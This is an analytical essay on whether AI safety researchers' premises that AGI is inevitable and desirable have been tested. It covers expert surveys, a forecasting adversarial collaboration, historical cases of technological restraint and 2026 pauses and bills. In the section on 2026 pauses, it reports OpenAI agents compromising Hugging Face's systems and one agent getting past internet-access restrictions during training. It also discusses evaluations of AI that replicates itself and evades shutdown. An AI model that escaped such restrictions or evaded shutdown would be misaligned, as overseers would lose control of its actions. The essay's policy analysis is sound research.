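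In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked respondents when "we should build" AGI, defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Only about 10 of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

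Overall, 23% of respondents wanted AGI as fast as possible, 28% wanted it soon, 42% chose "eventually, but not soon" and 7% chose never. Among the safety researchers, 75% chose "eventually" and apparently nobody chose never. This is fairly direct but limited evidence that they accept some form of the desirability premise. Ten people can't split 75% to 25%, so probably only eight of the ten answered. Even if 31% of all safety researchers thought that nobody should ever build AGI, a random sample of eight would include none of them about one time in 20, and these eight were not a random sample.

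"Eventually" is also ambiguous. A respondent might choose it because they think AGI would be wonderful once it is safe, or because they think humanity will build it at some point and later is better. Field did not ask whether AGI would arrive regardless of what anyone decided, so the answers don't distinguish the premise that AGI is desirable from the premise that it is inevitable.

The survey is more useful for finding people who might challenge the field. When respondents rated their agreement from 1 to 5 that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, safety researchers averaged 3.57, academics 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. Among all respondents, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Field published these results in January 2025, and some of the doubters have probably changed their minds because AI has advanced so much since. But at the time, alignment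 researchers could have found plenty of informed people at the same conferences who disagreed with them.

Larger surveys have mostly concerned dates and risks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. The answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. A date also doesn't show whether a researcher holds the inevitability premise, since someone who expects AGI in 2047 may or may not think governments could stop it.

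Changing one word in a survey question could help reveal a shared premise. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the 2023 survey with answers from the audience at a Harvard event. The median AI researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 5%, while the median audience member chose the 40–60% range. The two groups differ in many ways, and people who attend a talk on AI risk are likely to be worried already. But the Harvard question also included the word "unimpeded" in parentheses. If people took this to mean that nobody slows AI down, their answers leave out the chance that somebody does. A survey of alignment researchers could ask the question with and without the word. Anyone who gave the same answer both times would be assuming either that nobody will impede AI or that impeding it won't help,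 and could then explain which.

None of these surveys shows whether researchers have examined the premises they hold. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes ways newcomers could absorb a premise without questioning it, but an answer of "eventually" doesn't show whether the respondent has thought about the question for years or only for a few seconds. Asking respondents for the best argument against their answer, and when they last changed it, would help.

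### Unfamiliar or unconvinced?

Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the literature than from rejecting its premises. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems would tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals were. Respondents who knew the concept better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated.

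The correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The worry could also have come first, since worried people have more reason to read about the subject. Field also had respondents read a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article. The warnings had no clear effect on respondents' opinions.

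A few minutes of reading is a weak test of the suggestion, because nobody can absorb a literature that quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's dispute was a stronger test, because its participants had eight weeks.

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute had found in its 2022 tournament that experts were far more worried about AI than superforecasters were. To find out why, it ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account, and *Risk Analysis* later published an article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

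The organisers recruited 22 people. Eleven were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had each put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The other 11, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them. Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

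Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would shift their forecasts. They also argued on a private forum. The organisers and participants suggested about 250 cruxes, and the organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each. Each forecaster spent about an hour on each of four questions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

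The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and they could have learned about the reaction without taking part in the debate.

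Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding was not the main problem. At the end, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists largely matched. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. One participant called the two ways of thinking "default-failure" and "default-success". The concerned group assumed the world perishes unless a long chain of events saves it, while the sceptics assumed it carries on unless a long chain of events destroys it. Someone could learn all of the other side's arguments and still miss an assumption like that.

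The preparation was also uneven. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history and other material that Open Philanthropy's staff had suggested, and most of them attended three sessions with experts on AI risk. The concerned group had no comparable reading list from the sceptics. So the project was a reasonable test of whether the case for AI risk persuades sceptical forecasters, but a weaker test of whether outside criticism persuades people in the field.

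### Measuring a crux

To rank the cruxes, the organisers used a measure they call the value of information, defined as how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their forecast. Let U be the event that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and let C be the event the crux asks about. The value of information is

P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

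where D measures how far a new forecast q is from an old forecast p:

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The logarithms here are to base 10.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, her forecast will rise to 28%. Her forecasts have to be consistent, so if it doesn't happen her forecast must fall to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28)/0.65, or 15.7%. The first change has a D of 0.0080 and the second a D of 0.0027. Weighting each by its chance gives

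0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.0045.

If Alice could learn for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, the value would be 0.217. Her crux has about 2% of that value, which made it roughly as good as the better questions the concerned group found.

The measure gives little weight to dramatic but unlikely events. It also puts a low ceiling on what a confident person can expect to learn. A sceptic with a forecast of 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of ever moving above 1% without contradicting that forecast, because a higher chance would mean the forecast should already be above 0.1%. The organisers therefore reported each value as a percentage of the most that person could learn. For the median member of each group, the best single question reached 5% of that maximum among the concerned and 10% among the sceptics.

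### What would change their minds

The table shows five of the cruxes. Each figure is a group median, so the figures in a row may come from different people and may not be exactly consistent with each other.

| What might happen by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Concerned group's risk forecast if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk forecast if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
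| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| AI solves one of several famous problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| International agreements halt AI capabilities research for at least six months | 5% | 3% | 9% / 22% | 0.09% / 0.10% |

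Each group's best crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would not change their view at all if prominent alignment researchers became much less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think this reliance on like-minded people is mostly sensible, because a change of mind by someone whose reasoning you trust suggests that new evidence has appeared. It is less sensible if the trusted people share an error, since they may all fail to react to the same evidence, and a small field that waits for its leading figures to change their minds could take a long time to correct the error.

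The crux that did the most to bring the two sides together was whether evaluators would find dangerous AI abilities. One typical pair, whom the report calls Blake and Yael, started with forecasts of 0.2% and 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found the abilities, Yael's forecast would rise and Blake's would barely change, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they didn't, Yael's forecast would fall and the gap would shrink to about 19. Their combined forecast gave the discovery a 22% chance, so their expected gap was about 21.7 points, only about one point smaller than at the start.

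The mathematics question now looks settled, though a panel of experts will make the final decision. It covered the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The communities behind Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Both groups had thought such a result unlikely, though the sceptics had given it a higher chance. By their own forecasts, the result should hardly affect their views on risk. People can be badly wrong about the pace of AI and still keep their conclusions, because their disagreement is based on something else.

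The rankings deserve some caution because the organisers resampled their data and found that many of the cruxes could easily have come out in a different order. Participants' answers were also unstable. One question asked how two AI disasters of increasing size would affect the forecast of catastrophe. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said the disasters would raise it to 37%. After an hour, the median answer was 17%, below the group's starting forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute has put the forecasts and code online as *adversarial-collab*, so others can try different ways of ranking the questions.

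### The premise nobody disputed

The project's most important result for a study of shared premises came from a survey of long-term outcomes, added late at a participant's suggestion. The organisers listed 11 possibilities for the year 2100. One was that nobody would have developed "powerful AI", which they defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave this a 10% chance and the median concerned participant 12%, which Rosenberg and colleagues report as 90% and 88% confidence that powerful AI would arrive by 2100.

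Two groups whose forecasts of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 100 agreed almost exactly that the technology was coming. Their dispute showed that they shared this premise but did little to test it. The participants argued at length about how soon AI would surpass people and what would follow, but they were looking for cruxes that would explain their disagreement about risk, and a premise they shared could not explain it.

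The way the organisers chose the sceptics also weakens the agreement as evidence. They selected people for their low forecasts of extinction and the quality of their reasoning. They did not look for people who doubted that AI would become that capable, or who thought that societies would refuse to build it. People chosen for either of those views would have been more useful for testing the premise.

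The question was worth asking by the project's own measure, the value of information. Suppose someone shares the concerned group's starting forecast of 25% and its 88% confidence in powerful AI, and that only powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Learning that nobody would develop it would cut this person's forecast to zero, while learning that somebody would develop it would raise the forecast to 0.25/0.88, or about 28%. The value of information is then about 0.016, more than twice the median value of the concerned group's best crux for 2030 (0.0064). Waiting until 2100 for the answer is impractical, and the organisers had good reason to prefer questions that could be answered sooner. But the calculation shows that a premise can matter a great deal to people on both sides even though they agree about it, and a search that starts from their disagreements may never reach it.

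The survey also showed narrower agreement than the headline figures suggest. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that somebody would develop powerful AI but people would not deploy it widely, because of its cost, a coordinated decision or some other reason. The median concerned participant gave this outcome only 4%. Both groups expected the technology to exist, but the concerned group was much surer that people would use it widely. A moderator who had noticed the gap could have asked each side for past cases in which people built a powerful technology and then left it mostly unused.

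The concerned group also forecast a much lower risk, 9% instead of 22%, if there were an enforced pause in research of at least six months, but they gave such a pause only a 5% chance. Part of that difference may reflect other things that would have to be true for the world to agree on a pause. Still, these participants treated AI development as something a decision could affect, even though they thought this decision was unlikely. Three of them lowered their forecasts in the spring of 2023 because society had reacted more strongly than they had assumed it would.

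### Hopes as well as fears

The same survey contains a hint about the desirability premise. One outcome was that people deploy powerful AI, the population doesn't collapse, and the median person rates their life above 8 out of 10. The concerned group gave this a 38% chance and the sceptics 13.5%. The sceptics gave a middling future, with ratings between 4 and 8, a 25.5% chance, compared with 10% for the concerned group.

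The people most afraid of powerful AI were also the most hopeful about it. This fits the idea that alignment researchers think aligned AGI would be very good, and it may help explain why the safety researchers in Field's survey chose "eventually" over "never". But forecasts of how people will rate their lives don't show what the forecasters want. A participant could expect a 38% chance of a very good future and still think the risk is unjustified.

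Some participants also said that they would not necessarily mind if AI replaced humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The organisers asked only when this would happen. Asking whether it would be good, and for whom, would have exposed a disagreement about values, possibly one within each group.

### Common ground between two camps

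A more recent attempt to map a disagreement had a similar result. *AI 2027*, the scenario in which AI soon takes over its own development, came out in April 2025. So did *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. At a two-day workshop in July, people from both sides tried to find strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

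Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who attended the workshop, then drafted a statement. Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the scenario's authors (Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen) revised it until they were all satisfied. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It lists 11 points of agreement, and much of it concerns "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as they can, but faster and more cheaply.

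Both sides agreed that AI would remain a fairly normal technology until strong AGI existed, but that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within a decade. They thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but still fail at chores such as booking a flight in 2029. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI must not control critical systems, and that a secret burst of rapid self-improvement would be dangerous. They also wanted more transparency from AI companies and more technical expertise in government.

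Defining "strong AGI" did much to clarify the dispute. Once everyone used the term the same way, Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that it would transform the world, because they did not expect anyone to build it soon. They think AI will have to learn from use in the real world, which limits how fast it can advance. The scenario's authors expect progress to speed up sharply once AI automates AI research. Asterisk's article states this difference clearly, so the exercise surfaced a premise on each side. But the article named no observation that would settle the matter, as a reader pointed out in the comments. The authors said they were still working on measures that could distinguish the two futures.

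Some of the article's forecasts were too cautious, judging by Lifland's later estimates. All its authors thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, each two to four years later than it had been when *AI 2027* came out. In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier. All of them now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress a great deal. They gave AI a 35% to 65% chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

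The article also predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes it much harder to believe that AI will need human help with this for another two years. It doesn't strictly refute the prediction, because Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude far outpaced him near the end (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The two camps had agreed partly because they shared an expectation about the next few years, and their agreement was poor evidence that the expectation was right.

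None of the 11 points concerns whether anyone should build strong AGI or whether governments could prevent it. Someone who wanted a permanent ban could have signed most of the list, including the points about alignment, transparency and secret self-improvement, and their disagreement would have appeared only if they had proposed another point.

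## Examining the premise that AGI is inevitable

Neither dispute tested whether anyone could stop AGI. People who call it inevitable can mean several different things, some much better supported by evidence than others.

### Four claims

The premise breaks into four claims, each of which supports different choices about research.

| Claim | Choice that relies on it |
|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build AGI | Studying how to align AGI, and not only today's systems |
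| Arrival: someone will build it | Preparing for AGI instead of trying to prevent it |
| No delay: nobody can postpone it by much | Favouring projects that pay off within a year or two |
| Futility: one group's restraint changes nothing | Joining a leading AI company to make its work safer |

The claim that AGI will arrive implies that AGI is feasible, but not that it can't be delayed. Someone could be certain that AGI will exist by 2100 and still think governments could push it back from 2030 to 2060. The claim that a pause would be futile is different from the claim that AGI can't be delayed. A pause by one company might achieve nothing even if a pause by all of them would achieve a great deal. A company's pause could also make the first AGI safer without changing when it arrives, and then the pause would not have been futile.

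Alignment researchers can justify their own work without most of these claims about inevitability, but they need the stronger ones to justify leaving other work out. A ten-year theoretical project looks pointless if AGI must arrive in three years, but sensible if a pause could give it enough time. The claim that holding back is futile matters most for career decisions. In his newsletter Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely describes the reasoning inside AI companies as "if we don't, someone else will do it", and less responsibly.

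Some research depends on rejecting these claims. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that leading AI developers coordinate pauses based on tests for dangerous capabilities, which would be pointless if joint restraint could not slow development. It cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Those experts probably thought pausing could be useful, though a few may have thought it right regardless of its effect.

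The no-delay claim can also mean either that governments and companies can't delay AGI or that they won't, and the two are easy to confuse. In the 2023 dispute, the concerned group gave a 5% chance of an enforced six-month pause by 2030, which is a forecast about what people will choose. If everyone who could bring about a pause does nothing because one seems unlikely, the forecast will come true without showing that they lacked the power.

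### What the results of 2026 support

The evidence for feasibility became much stronger in 2026. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its leaders and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, openly invoked the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Within a week, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" and that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the Millennium Prize problems. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform people across most economically valuable work, and most of that work isn't mathematics, so a proof doesn't meet the definition. But anyone who still denies feasibility has to name some cognitive work that AI could never learn, and there are fewer candidates every few months.

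These results also make arrival more likely, since companies will invest more readily in something that looks within reach.

The companies' results are poor evidence for the no-delay claim because the companies got them while trying to move quickly. Fast progress is equally likely whether nobody can slow AI down or governments can but have not tried, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind about which is true. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues of the AI Futures Project has the same limit. They assumed no major deliberate slowdown when they gave 2027 as the date for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, and their forecast did not cover whether people could bring about such a slowdown.

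Fast progress does support the no-delay claim indirectly, because it leaves governments less time to agree on anything.

### Rivals, falling costs and open models

Some arguments for inevitability are little more than slogans. Lovely quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling the New York Times in 2019 that "Technology happens because it is possible". He also quotes the manifesto of effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological progress, which compares progress to a ratchet that turns only one way. Lovely replies that technology results from human choices and that people have steered it before.

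A better argument starts from those choices. A company that stops work may lose its customers, staff and investors to a rival, and a country that stops may face an enemy with better weapons. "We can't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Suppose the leading company is 12 months from AGI and its nearest rival is three months behind. If the leader stops for good, the rival gets there in 15 months, so the leader has given up its lead to delay AGI by three months. The delay would be longer if the rival had been making progress partly by copying the leader. If the rival worked at half speed without a leader to follow, it would need 30 months, and the leader's stopping would delay AGI by 18 months. The claim that stopping is futile therefore depends a good deal on how much followers rely on leaders, which people who make the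 claim rarely discuss.

Falling costs make restraint harder to enforce. If AGI cost $10 billion to build and the cost halved every year, it would cost about $78 million after seven years. Inspectors who began by watching a handful of companies would eventually have to watch thousands. Open models add to the problem because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can copy them and the release can't be reversed.

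This is a strong case against stopping AGI forever but a weaker one against delaying it, because in the cost example inspectors might hold AGI back for several years before the task became hopeless. That could be long enough for a good deal of alignment research.

### When rivals would rather slow down

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that a slowdown may soon be needed but that no company can risk slowing down alone.

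In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed down. Whether AI companies are in one depends on how dangerous they think racing is.

Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100. They split it equally if both race or both slow down, but a company that races alone gets 80 and leaves its rival 20. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if both slow down and r if either races. A catastrophe destroys the prize and costs each company a further L. If its rival slows down, a company can expect

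slowing: 50 × 0.95 − 0.05L

racing: 80(1 − r) − rL

With L at 100 and r at 10%, racing is worth 62 and slowing is worth 42.5, so the company races. Slowing becomes the better choice if r is above about 21%, or if r stays at 10% and the company considers a catastrophe about five times as bad as the whole prize is good (L above 490). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and most people would presumably consider everyone's death more than five times as bad as losing a market.

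If a company's rival races, the company still does better to race too. So two frightened companies could either both race or both slow down, depending on whether they trust each other. To slow down, they would need to be persuaded of the danger and have a way to check on each other.

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, has similarly argued that AI need not be an ordinary arms race, because winning is worth little to anyone who expects to lose control of the AI. The argument is sound, but it requires the rivals to agree about the danger. A company that puts r at 1% will race even if all its competitors are frightened, and Bessent evidently thought that falling behind China was the worse risk.

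### Technologies that people held back

Another way to test whether AGI is inevitable is to look at the historical record. AI Impacts has collected cases in which someone had a large incentive to pursue a technology but held back. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough values for three cases the group has investigated.

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) estimates the cost at only about a thousandth of that. Scientists and environmental groups have prevented even small experiments, partly because nobody has shown the technology to be safe, which is hard to do without experiments. The taboo on research weakened in 2006, when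 Paul Crutzen, an influential climate scientist, published a paper on the idea. Within two years the number of papers on it had grown more than 20-fold.

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made Covid-19 vaccines available more than a month sooner, which AI Impacts estimates would have been worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion and saved 100,000 to a million lives. But the first challenge trial of a Covid vaccine took place only after regulators had approved several conventionally tested vaccines. The ethics boards that review medical research have little reason to take risks, because people blame them for a trial that goes wrong but not for one that never happens.

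Several countries have also restricted nuclear power. Italy banned it, and safety rules in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build. AI Impacts estimates that these restrictions have cost $1 billion to $10 billion and led to 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year.

Korzekwa's main doubt about these cases is that the people who held back may not have had much to gain. A cooler planet benefits everyone, and Pfizer might not have earned much more by selling its vaccine two months earlier. Companies can capture the value of AI more easily, as investors evidently believe.

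### Narrowing the reference class

A forecaster could take the outside view of the arrival claim by asking how often everyone has held back from a tempting technology. The answer depends heavily on which cases are chosen. This table adds four well-known cases to the three from AI Impacts.

| Technology | Large military or commercial gain for whoever goes ahead? | What happened | Did everyone hold back? |
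|---|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | No | Nobody has deployed it at scale | Yes |
| Human cloning | No | Many countries banned it, and nobody is known to have done it | Yes |
| Covid challenge trials | Probably not | Researchers ran them late | No |
| Radiological weapons | Doubtful | The US, Britain and the Soviet Union gave them up | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Yes | The Soviet Union kept a secret programme despite a treaty | No |
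| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Most states that considered them gave up, but nine have them | No |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Some countries banned it and others built it | No |

Everyone held back in three of the seven cases (43%). This happened with none of the three technologies that clearly offered a large military or commercial gain, or with one of four if radiological weapons are included. AGI belongs in this group, so the narrower comparison supports the claim that AGI will arrive, but it rests on very few cases. Even if everyone held back from half of all such technologies, there would be a one-in-eight chance of finding no examples among three.

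Every technology in the table was included because somebody held back, so neither percentage is a base rate. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* describes finding cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature for examples of restraint. This is a reasonable way to learn how restraint works, but it can't show how common restraint is.

Ordinary histories of technology have the opposite bias, because people write more about technologies that somebody built than about ones people held back from. Suppose there have been 100 tempting technologies, and people built 90 and held back from ten. A researcher looking for restraint might find only eight of the ten and none of the 90. A historian of inventions might find 85 of the 90 and one of the ten, and conclude that people hold back about 1% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

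Researchers could do better by starting with a list made before the outcomes were known, such as the weapons that military planners proposed in the 1950s. They would then record which weapons were built, which were rejected because of cost or because they didn't work, and which could have been built but were deliberately not pursued. The last two groups would be difficult to separate, because officials who give up a weapon for moral or political reasons may find it convenient to call it impractical.

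### Delay and abandonment

To assess the no-delay claim, it helps to ask how much later a technology arrived because people held back. None of the three high-value technologies in the table disappeared, but restraint kept many countries from having them for decades. Korzekwa also describes how restraint can reinforce itself by keeping costs high. The cost of a new technology usually falls by a constant fraction each time the total amount built doubles. If a nuclear plant became 20% cheaper with each doubling, ten doublings would cut the cost to 11% of the original, but a country that stopped after three would still pay 51%. In practice, opposition and regulation made new plants more expensive from about 1970, which gave people another reason not to build them.

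AI may not follow this pattern. A company could develop dangerous AI that the public hardly uses, especially if the AI does its own research inside the company. Chips could also keep improving during a pause in training, so a two-year pause might delay AGI by less than two years.

Treaties and diplomacy limited how many countries got nuclear weapons, but did not delay the first bomb. Korzekwa points out that the danger from most past technologies grew with the number built, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, controls that worked as well as those on nuclear power would not be good enough.

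AI training would also be harder for inspectors to detect than the construction of a nuclear plant, because a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

A small scientific community can have a lot of influence over a technology at an early stage. Climate scientists held back geoengineering research for decades, and one prominent member of the field helped end that restraint. AI researchers probably missed their chance to create a similar taboo, since so many people have already built careers in AI, but they may still have some influence over what companies and governments treat as acceptable.

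### Pauses and bills in 2026

The clearest evidence against the strongest form of the no-delay claim is that a leading company has twice stopped some of its own work while competing with other developers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's agents had compromised Hugging Face's systems, and there were early signs that Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. In August, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI said that its new security measures had brought great cost and delays, and that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

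On September 20 an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the fault and done more testing. It resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

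Together the two pauses lasted 25 days, and they did not stop everything. OpenAI was fixing particular faults, so its decisions are weak evidence about whether it would stop for a year while its rivals carried on. But those decisions did change how the company trains its models, which is a counterexample to the futility claim if the claim is read literally.

OpenAI's pause did not immediately spread. Days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that neither company was stopping. Yet Anthropic had called in June for a global pause in AI development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A company could reasonably hold both positions if it thought its own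 safeguards were adequate for now or that only a joint pause would work.

Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman talked to his staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. A week earlier, in a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state AI safety laws had called on the companies to agree on a joint framework for pacing their work. Such support is easy to give before it requires any sacrifice. Assembly member Alex Bores points out that OpenAI has tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits.

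Congress could make restraint compulsory. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare three proposals, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Only the SAFE AI Act would directly address the speed of development. It would let a government testing centre limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities and, in effect, ban fully automated AI research. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, announced an outline in November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

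Until one of them passes, these bills are only weak evidence against the view that no government will try to slow AI, and they are no evidence about whether the attempt would work. Timing is the biggest practical problem. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt development, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to begin. Even if Congress passed it on January 1, 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, after the date by which Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace the best human researchers. An American law would also leave Bessent's objection about China unanswered.

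### A proposed test of the no-delay claim

An adversarial collaboration could examine the no-delay claim more directly. What follows is a proposal, and nobody has run the study.

The two sides would first agree on a version of the claim that could be false, such as "No realistic action by governments and companies could delay AGI by at least two years." They would also have to agree on how to define AGI and which actions count as realistic.

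The claim's defenders might include an economist who studies competition between AI companies, a China specialist who expects Beijing to continue regardless of what Washington does, and an engineer who builds open models. Its critics might include Jeffrey Heninger, who researched the restraint cases for AI Impacts; someone who has inspected nuclear sites under a treaty; and a specialist in the supply of AI chips who thinks inspectors could track the chips. The arbiter would come from outside AI.

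Arvind Narayanan or Sayash Kapoor could be the third adversary, who rejects something both sides accept. They think AI has to learn from use in the real world, so they might deny that a few companies could soon build AGI inside their data centres. If they are right, ordinary obstacles could delay AGI more than any treaty would.

Two questions could be answered by the start of 2028. One is a forecast of whether at least two of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI will suspend training of their most capable models for the same 30 days in 2027, under a public agreement or government order that outsiders have checked. The answer would show whether companies will act together, which OpenAI's pauses could not show because it paused alone.

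The other is an experiment, which the group would finish by the end of 2027, to test whether inspectors can recognise a large AI training run without seeing the code. Data centres would run 20 jobs, ten training an advanced model and ten doing other demanding work. Inspectors would see only records of power use, network traffic and chips. They would pass if they identified at least nine of the ten training runs and raised no more than one false alarm. Someone guessing by coin toss would pass about once in 8,700 attempts. The claim's defenders would choose how to disguise the training runs, because they have the strongest motive to make the inspectors fail.

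Before the experiment, each side would write down how likely a pass is if the no-delay claim is true and if it is false. Suppose a defender is 80% confident in the claim, and puts the chance of a pass at 30% if the claim is true and 60% if it is false. A pass should lower their confidence to 67%, and a failure should raise it to about 88%. The changes are modest because a government that can detect training runs may still choose not to stop them, or may have no access to the data centre.

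The defenders should raise that last objection before the trial, because they may be tempted to raise it only after seeing the result. The critics could make a similar excuse about the forecast. If 2027 passes without a joint pause, they could say that the companies were able to pause but chose not to. They should therefore state in advance how many such years, and how much danger during them, would persuade them that "won't" had become equivalent in practice to "can't".

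## Examining the premise that AGI is desirable

Whether anyone can delay AGI matters only if there is a good reason to delay it. Field surveyed a small number of safety researchers, and most said that people should build AGI "eventually", which could mean several things. A researcher might think that aligned AGI would be good but deny that sooner is better, that the benefits justify the risk, or that the people affected would accept it.

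Each of these claims mixes questions that evidence can help answer with a judgment about values, which no forecast can settle.

| Claim | What evidence could help show | What remains a value judgment |
|---|---|---|
| AGI would be good if aligned | What happens to health, wages and elections when AI does what its developers intend | How much comfort makes up for a loss of control |
| Good soon rather than late | How many lives a delay would cost, and how much it would lower the risk | How much future people count |
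| Good enough to justify the risk | How likely a catastrophe is | How large a gain would make up for that chance |
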